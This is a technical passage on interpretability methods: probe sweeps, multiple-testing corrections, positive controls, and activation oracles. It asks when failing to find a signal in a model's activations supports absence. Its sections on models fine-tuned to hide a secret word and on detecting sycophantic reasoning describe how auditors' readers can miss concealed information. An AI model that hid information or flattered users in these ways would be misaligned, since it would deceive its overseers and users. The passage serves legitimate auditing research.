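In a weighted sum of layers, equal weights cancel a feature that points in one direction at layer 10 and in the opposite direction at layer 20. The weights can't be negative, so the probe can only avoid this by weighting one layer more than the other. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) guards against the problem by training both a single-layer probe and a mixing probe for every layer and task.

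Concatenating the layers avoids cancellation because the probe has a separate weight for every coordinate of every layer. For 36 layers of 4,096 coordinates, that is 147,456 weights for one token. With only 5,000 training prompts, a linear probe of this size can usually fit even random labels, and if it fails on new prompts, it may just have had too little data. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' inconclusive probes of every site at once may have had this problem. Concatenating a few neighbouring layers is safer. Readers that are language models can also benefit from several layers, as the multi-layer NLA did.

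An attention-pooled probe combines tokens instead. It learns a vector q, scores each token's state hₜ by q · hₜ, converts the scores into weights αₜ that sum to one, and classifies the sum Σ αₜhₜ. Because the weights depend on the states, the probe can detect a signal that appears at a different token in each prompt.

In the earlier example of a signal at one of 16 tokens, plain averaging reduced the signal to 0.08 times the length of the rest of the vector. If the probe gives the right token a weight of 0.9, the ratio returns to 0.31, the same as at that token alone. But the probe has to learn both which token to weight and what signal to detect from the same labels. If it never learns to weight the right token, the result looks like a true absence.

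### When a coarse grid fails

Researchers often save time by reading only some layers. This can work for the residual stream, since what a component writes there persists until something removes it. But if a signal lasts for two layers and researchers read every fourth, they miss it half the time. If they also read only every second token role, they miss such a signal at a single token 75% of the time. A researcher who reads a 36-layer model at depths of 25%, 50% and 75% reads layers 9, 18 and 27, and so misses a signal present only in layers 19 to 26.

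Skipping layers is riskier when reading attention and MLP outputs than when reading the residual stream, because each output exists only at its own layer. A researcher who skips the attention output of layer 22 misses whatever that layer's heads write, although the residual stream may still contain it at layer 24.

A common shortcut is to run a coarse grid and then read every layer around its peaks. This gives a more precise location for a signal the grid has already detected. But it misses a signal that the model writes in layer 19 and erases in layer 23 if the grid skips from layer 18 to layer 27 and finds no peak at either.

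Patching sites in groups covers the gaps with fewer patches. Replacing a token's residual-stream states at all layers together, as Ma and Rui did, takes 20 patches for 20 token roles instead of 720. Kramár and colleagues describe a more general version, which patches fixed blocks of components and then tests the members of the blocks with the largest effects. Dividing the 2,160 sites into 60 blocks of 36 takes 60 patches, plus 36 for each block whose members are tested individually.

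Large blocks take longer to search within, while small blocks mean there are more to test. Opposing effects within a block can also cancel, so a block that shows no effect may still contain sites that matter. Repeating the search with the sites grouped differently makes it less likely that the same sites cancel each time.

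## What a negative result supports after a sweep

Suppose a sweep of all 2,160 sites finds no trace of a property. The reader may work well but have missed the right place, for instance because the list of token roles left out the one that matters. It may have read a good site and failed there. Or the model may hold nothing about the property in an accessible form. Further tests can separate these explanations:

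| Test | Reader in the wrong place | Faulty reader | Nothing accessible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reader, sites outside the sweep | finds it | fails | fails |
| Different kind of reader, same sites | fails | finds it | fails |
| Same reader, after planting the property at the site | finds it | fails | finds it |

No single test separates all three. Each test can also go wrong, partly because "finds it" and "fails" are statistical judgements.

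### Luck across 2,160 sites

A probe tested on yes-or-no items, half of them "yes", gets about 50% right at a site that holds no information about the answer. By the usual 5% standard, a score counts as a discovery if guessing would reach it at most 5% of the time. A sweep of 2,160 sites that all lack this information therefore gives 2,160 × 0.05 = 108 false positives on average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving 0.05/2,160 = 0.000023 per site. This keeps the chance of even one false positive in the whole sweep at or below 5%. On 200 items, the accuracy of a guessing probe has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/200) = 3.54 percentage points. A normal variable exceeds its mean by 4.07 standard deviations with probability 0.000023, so a site has to reach

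50 + 4.07 × 3.54 = 64.4%.

Suppose one site carries a weak signal, and a probe there is right 60% of the time in the long run. Its accuracy on 200 items has a standard deviation of 3.46 points, so the corrected threshold of 64.4% is 1.27 standard deviations above its mean, and the site passes about one time in ten. (An exact binomial calculation requires 130 correct answers, or 65%, and the site passes 8% of the time.) If the researcher had tested this site alone, the threshold would have been 55.8% and the site would have passed 89% of the time. The correction reduces the risk of falsely claiming a signal is present, but makes false absences much more likely.

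More test items are the simplest remedy:

| Test items | Accuracy needed in a sweep of 2,160 sites | Chance that a 60% site passes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 64.4% | 10% |
| 400 | 60.2% | 47% |
| 600 | 58.3% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 56.4% | 99% |

Another remedy is to choose the best site on one set of items and test it on a second set. The second step is a single test, so it needs no correction for the number of sites searched, and choosing the best site doesn't inflate its accuracy on the second set. This works well when many sites carry the signal, like the 36 states that held the key's colour, but badly when only one does. If the sites are independent, the highest-scoring of 2,159 sites without the signal typically reaches about 62% on 200 items, so a single site with a true accuracy of 60% would score highest only a little over a quarter of the time.

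A permutation test of the maximum accounts for similarities between sites. The researcher shuffles the test labels identically for every site, rescores all the probes and records only the highest accuracy in the sweep. Repeating this a thousand times shows how high the best score gets by luck, and the threshold is the value that 5% of these maxima exceed. Neighbouring layers share much of their content, so their probes tend to score high by luck on the same shuffles. If the 2,160 sites behave like 200 separate tests, the threshold falls to 62.3%, and the 60% site passes a quarter of the time instead of a tenth.

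None of these tests directly supports absence, because a site that misses the threshold may still carry a signal. To support absence, the researcher has to show that every site scores too low for a signal of a stated size. With 200 items, a site with a true accuracy of 60% would score below 54.3% only 5% of the time, so a score below 54.3% rules out 60% accuracy at that site. But an empty site would score above 54.3% about 11% of the time, which would leave about 240 of 2,160 empty sites undecided. With 800 items, a sweep of empty sites would rule out 60% accuracy at every site more than 90% of the time. This test needs no Bonferroni correction, because the claim requires every site to pass. Kramár and colleagues' upper bound on missed effects applies the same reasoning to patching.

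### Planting a known signal

A positive control shows whether the reader could have found the property. The researcher adds a known signal to the activations, varies its strength and site, and counts how often the reader detects it. For a probe, the researcher can estimate the result with a calculation. If the planted signal is +s for "yes" and −s for "no" along one direction, and the other activity along that direction has a standard deviation of 1, a well-trained probe is right with probability Φ(s), as in the example of a rhyme split over five heads.

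| Strength s | Accuracy of a good probe | Chance of passing the 64.4% threshold on 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57.9% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 61.8% | 22% |
| 0.4 | 65.5% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 93% |

If this sweep finds nothing, a signal of strength 0.5 at one of its sites is unlikely, but a signal of 0.3 could easily be there.

Bazzani and Mossing's experiment with injected concepts is a positive control for natural language autoencoders (NLAs). They changed each state h at layer 12 to

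h + αmv,

where v is the concept's direction with length 1, m is the median length of activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. They left out one concept, xylophones, because adding its direction did not make Qwen3-8B write about xylophones. Without such a check, a failed reading could mean that the planting went wrong.

Their standard strength is α = 1, which adds a vector as long as a typical activation. A reader that detects such a large addition may still miss a concept that the model represents at its natural strength. The site also matters, since the NLA gave weaker results from layer 24.

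A reader can also become less sensitive as it becomes more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs for another 50 rounds with a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. The descriptions became more accurate but mentioned injected concepts less often. When they had earlier applied a similar penalty throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. A researcher who chooses a reader because it makes few false claims should therefore expect more omissions and measure them.

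The researcher chooses the form of a planted signal. If the model stores the property differently, for instance by magnitude as in the recurrent networks, a method can detect the planted signal and still miss the property. Taboo models partly avoid this problem because training determines how they store the secret word.

### Oracles that learn not to report a word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an activation oracle on the model under investigation can make the oracle worse at reporting what that model hides. One reason to train on that model is that its activations may differ from those of the original.

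The experiment used versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to hide "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". Oracles trained by the same method on activations from different versions were each asked for the hidden word. The table gives averages over the five words and five kinds of prompt, for models trained only on conversations in which they give hints.

| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Exact word or close associate |
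|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle that had never seen a taboo model did best. On models trained to refuse questions about the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

The blind spot is specific to the hidden word rather than to the model. Bersia and Gaintseva trained further models to hide both "leaf" and "moon". On these models, oracles trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and oracles trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. One plausible reason is that the hidden word was present throughout the oracle's training but rarely helped with the answer, so training may have rewarded the oracle for ignoring it.

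To find out where the word gets lost, the researchers trained linear probes on the oracles' activations. At layer 33 of 36, the probes identified the source model's hidden word from five options with 90 to 100% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing, except on unrelated prompts such as arithmetic questions. But when a model gave hints about "leaf", a logit lens at the same layer typically ranked "leaf" third in the original oracle, 68th in the oracle trained on a "moon" model, and 8,788th in the oracle trained on a "leaf" model. Removing the fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 of the affected oracles did the most to restore the word's probability.

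The probes could have succeeded without reading the word, because fine-tuning leaves other traces by which a probe could recognise a particular model. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this for the probes they trained on the taboo models, and it also applies to the probes inside the oracles. Those probes also read an average over the oracle's answer, so they could pick up a related word such as "tree". The original oracle's 94% is better evidence that the activations contained the word, since that oracle had to name it.

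An ordinary positive control could miss this fault. An oracle trained on a "leaf" model might detect a planted "moon" and seem to work well even if it can't detect "leaf". The auditor would have to plant the property in question, which they can't do without knowing what the model hides. Comparing the oracle with one trained on the original model is more practical.

### When a reader answers "No"

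Readers can also fail at the last step, when they turn extracted information into an answer. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with the user. The oracle's answers were right half the time, no better than chance. But the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. The oracle answered "No" to most of these questions, even when "Yes" was correct, but it gave "Yes" a higher score when "Yes" was correct than when it wasn't.

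For example, suppose the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No" averages −2 for sycophantic reasoning and −4 for other reasoning. The oracle answers "No" whenever the difference is negative, so nearly all its answers are "No". Moving the threshold to −3 would recover most of the information. If the two groups of scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.83 corresponds to 75% accuracy at the best threshold.

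Bauer and colleagues therefore recommend AUC over accuracy for yes-or-no questions, and they attribute some earlier near-chance results for oracles largely to this effect. AUC also depends less on the question's wording. But calculating AUC requires cases with known answers, so an auditor who gets a single "No" from an unfamiliar model can't calculate it and has no basis for moving the threshold.

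Open-ended questions have a similar problem. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on models hiding one of 20 words. It compared the oracle's free answer with a forced choice, in which the oracle scored all 20 words and the highest-scoring word was taken as its answer. The table gives the share of correct answers in 6,000 samples per oracle and method.

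| Oracle | Free answer | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% |

Almost all the wrong free-text answers contained none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. Forced choice found the right word in a third to a half of these cases. Even when none of 20 sampled answers named the word, forced choice found it about one time in four, compared with one in twenty by chance. Torrielli and colleagues explain that generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the right answer in free text but can't do so in forced choice.

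Forced choice has drawbacks as evidence of absence. It requires a list that includes the right word, and it always returns some word, even for a model with no secret. An auditor would also have to run it on models without secrets and compare the scores.

Torrielli and colleagues also examined whether an oracle's confidence is calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The confidence numbers that the oracles stated when asked were useless. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Agreement among 20 sampled answers was the most reliable measure for free text. The forced-choice scores separated right answers from wrong ones best, with an AUC of at least 0.92 for every oracle. An oracle's stated certainty that there is no secret is therefore not additional evidence that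 there is none.

Reading at the wrong depth can look like having a faulty reader. In a test of different layers, the oracle for Qwen3.6-27B found the word 6% of the time from halfway through the model, barely above chance, and 41% of the time from three quarters of the way through, though it had trained on both depths. For Gemma-2-9B, the best of the trained depths was a quarter of the way through. An auditor who used one model's best depth on another model could therefore get near-chance results from a working oracle.

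### Two evaluations that stopped improving

Some negative results persist after many changes to the reader. Bazzani and Mossing compared four versions of their NLA, with three training runs each. Most evaluations improved with the changes, but recognising that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer and identifying the age group of a blog's author did not.

For the hint evaluation, Qwen3-8B received 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, then a final question with the square beside a wrong one. The researchers counted the model as influenced if it chose the marked option but answered correctly without the square, and as not influenced if it gave the same wrong answer either way. A judge tried to use the NLA's description of the state at the last square to distinguish 438 cases of each kind.

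Bazzani and Mossing offer three reasons why an NLA might fail to report more information:

- The activations may not contain it. They consider this possible for both evaluations. Several activation-based methods, including NLAs, have done no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The text itself may reveal little about age, since the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 also inferred age less well than it inferred a book's period or a writer's native language.
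- Training may not reward it, because mentioning it does little to help reconstruct the activation.
- Training may reward it, but the NLA may not have learned to report it yet. Scores for injected concepts, like those for secret words, kept rising for most of training.

In both evaluations, scores rose steeply in the first 100 rounds of training before levelling off, so the activations contain some of the information. It is unclear whether they contain more than appears in the NLAs' output.

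The plateau doesn't settle this, because all four versions reconstruct layer 24 at the same kind of token. If training fails to reward information about hints in one version, it may fail in the others too. The hint evaluation may also read the activation too early. When other options follow the marked one, the state at the square cannot reflect them, so the model has not yet compared all the options. Reading at the token just before the answer would test this, and a probe trained directly on the 876 cases would avoid the NLA's training objective.

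### A signal that fades during training

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, makes a stronger case for a real gap. The paper tests whether a probe can detect when a model's prediction is worse than its output suggests. The loss on a token is high when the model gave that token a low probability. Carmichael first predicts the loss from the model's confidence and the length of its activation vector, then trains a linear probe to tell whether the actual loss is above or below this prediction. Carmichael then measures the correlation between the probe's score and the loss, after removing what confidence and vector length explain.

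In five of 26 models, no measured layer had a correlation in the range found in the others. The clearest comparison is within Pythia, a family of models trained with nearly the same recipe, where six configurations scored between 0.21 and 0.38. Three Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored only about 0.10 at their best layers, although one has 3.5 times as many parameters as another.

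Carmichael checked several possible causes of a false absence. Probes with a hidden layer reached at most 0.172 in the affected models, still below the lowest healthy score. More training data didn't help either, although too little data had produced a false absence in another model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. That model has 896 numbers per state, and its score stayed near the detection limit with fewer than 450 training tokens per number but rose to 0.215 with more than 600. Those low scores were very consistent between runs, so consistency doesn't prove that a probe had enough data.

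The best evidence comes from training checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B. The correlation was 0.297 in the earliest checkpoint and 0.314 soon afterwards, but 0.106 at the end. The early checkpoints are a natural positive control, because the same kind of probe found the signal in the same architecture. Pythia 1B also began with a strong signal (0.315) and kept most of it (0.246), yet the 1.4B model became better at predicting text.

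But some signal remains. When Carmichael shuffled the labels for Pythia 1.4B ten times, the average correlation was −0.002, and the real probe beat every shuffled one. These results support the claim that the signal became much weaker for these probes. Because they read only the residual stream at the token itself, they could miss information that training may have moved to another token or into a different form.

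The measure also leaves out anything that confidence already reveals. A model could therefore score low because its output already exposes most of what it represents about its errors, rather than because it represents little about them. The title attributes the difference to architecture, but training evidently matters too, since Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.313 and 0.093 despite having the same number of layers and heads and the same vector size.

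### Counting failed logins

Counting may be another real gap. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, processed about 4,000 simulated login sessions in which three failed attempts lock an account. A linear probe on its activations identified the account's state 88.6% of the time. But when only the order of events determined the state, the probe distinguished "two failures" from "locked" 50.8% of the time, and no layer did meaningfully better. In a second set of sessions that stated the rule at the start, the probe reached 56%.

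When the probe is wrong, the model may hold a wrong count, or the probe may be guessing. A split-half test helps distinguish these explanations by training two new probes on separate halves of the data and comparing them on the cases the original probe got wrong. If the activations contain a definite but wrong count, both probes should usually report the same wrong state. Here they agreed only 34% of the time, although the original probe had been 79 to 93% confident in its errors. This suggests that the original probe was guessing and that its confidence was not evidence of what the model represented.

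The test does not show that the model had no access to the count. Two probes fitted to the wrong directions would also disagree, and each was trained on only half the data. The errors also weren't purely random. The probe correctly classified "two failures" 82% of the time right after a failed attempt, but only 10% of the time after five to eight uneventful turns, when its output was mostly "locked".

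The model also read the sessions without having to act on them. It may have left the failures at their own tokens, to be counted if a later step needed the total, just as the key's colour stayed at its token until it was needed to answer a question. Reading the model when it has to decide whether to log in again would be a better test.

### Whether repeated failure is strong evidence

Yetman argues that one failed probe is poor evidence of absence. An adult might follow scavenger hunt clues that a child cannot, and a model's later layers can likewise use information that a simple probe misses. But if all attempted probes fail, Yetman concludes that there is "strong (though defeasible) evidence" that the information is not present. In such cases, the model probably relies on something like a look-up table instead of a representation.

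This argument needs a different notion of information from Yetman's, which counts a state as carrying information about a feature if their mutual information is above zero. By the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, this holds for almost any feature the prompt determines, however many probes fail. Repeated failure can be evidence that the information is not in an accessible form, and whether the model can exploit the information also depends on its accessibility.

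Even then, the strength of the evidence depends on why the probes fail. Suppose the information is as likely to be present as absent, probes never report it when it is absent, and each probe misses it 30% of the time when it is present. The table gives the probability that the information is absent after every probe has failed. In the last column, 20 percentage points of the 30% miss rate come from a cause that affects all the probes, such as a wrong token or unsuitable labels.

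| Failed probes | Probes fail independently | Probes partly share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 3 | 97% | 83% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 83% |

If probes fail independently, Yetman's conclusion is right, and negative results from three probes are already persuasive. If their failures share a cause, probes after the third add almost nothing, because the probability of absence cannot rise above 1/1.2, or about 83%.

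Probes in a sweep often fail for a shared reason, such as the black and white labels in the Othello experiments. Yetman recommends trying many different probes, chosen by size and structure, but these can still all use the same labels and token. Changing the labels or token is more useful than adding another probe of the same kind.

Failed probes give even weaker support for the conclusion that a model uses a look-up table. In Yetman's own example, a driver without a map could find a school by following a simple rule, such as taking every right turn, which is neither a map nor a memorised route. A model can also compute a property only when a later token needs it. In both cases, the probes would find no stored representation at the site they read, even though the model has not memorised its answers.
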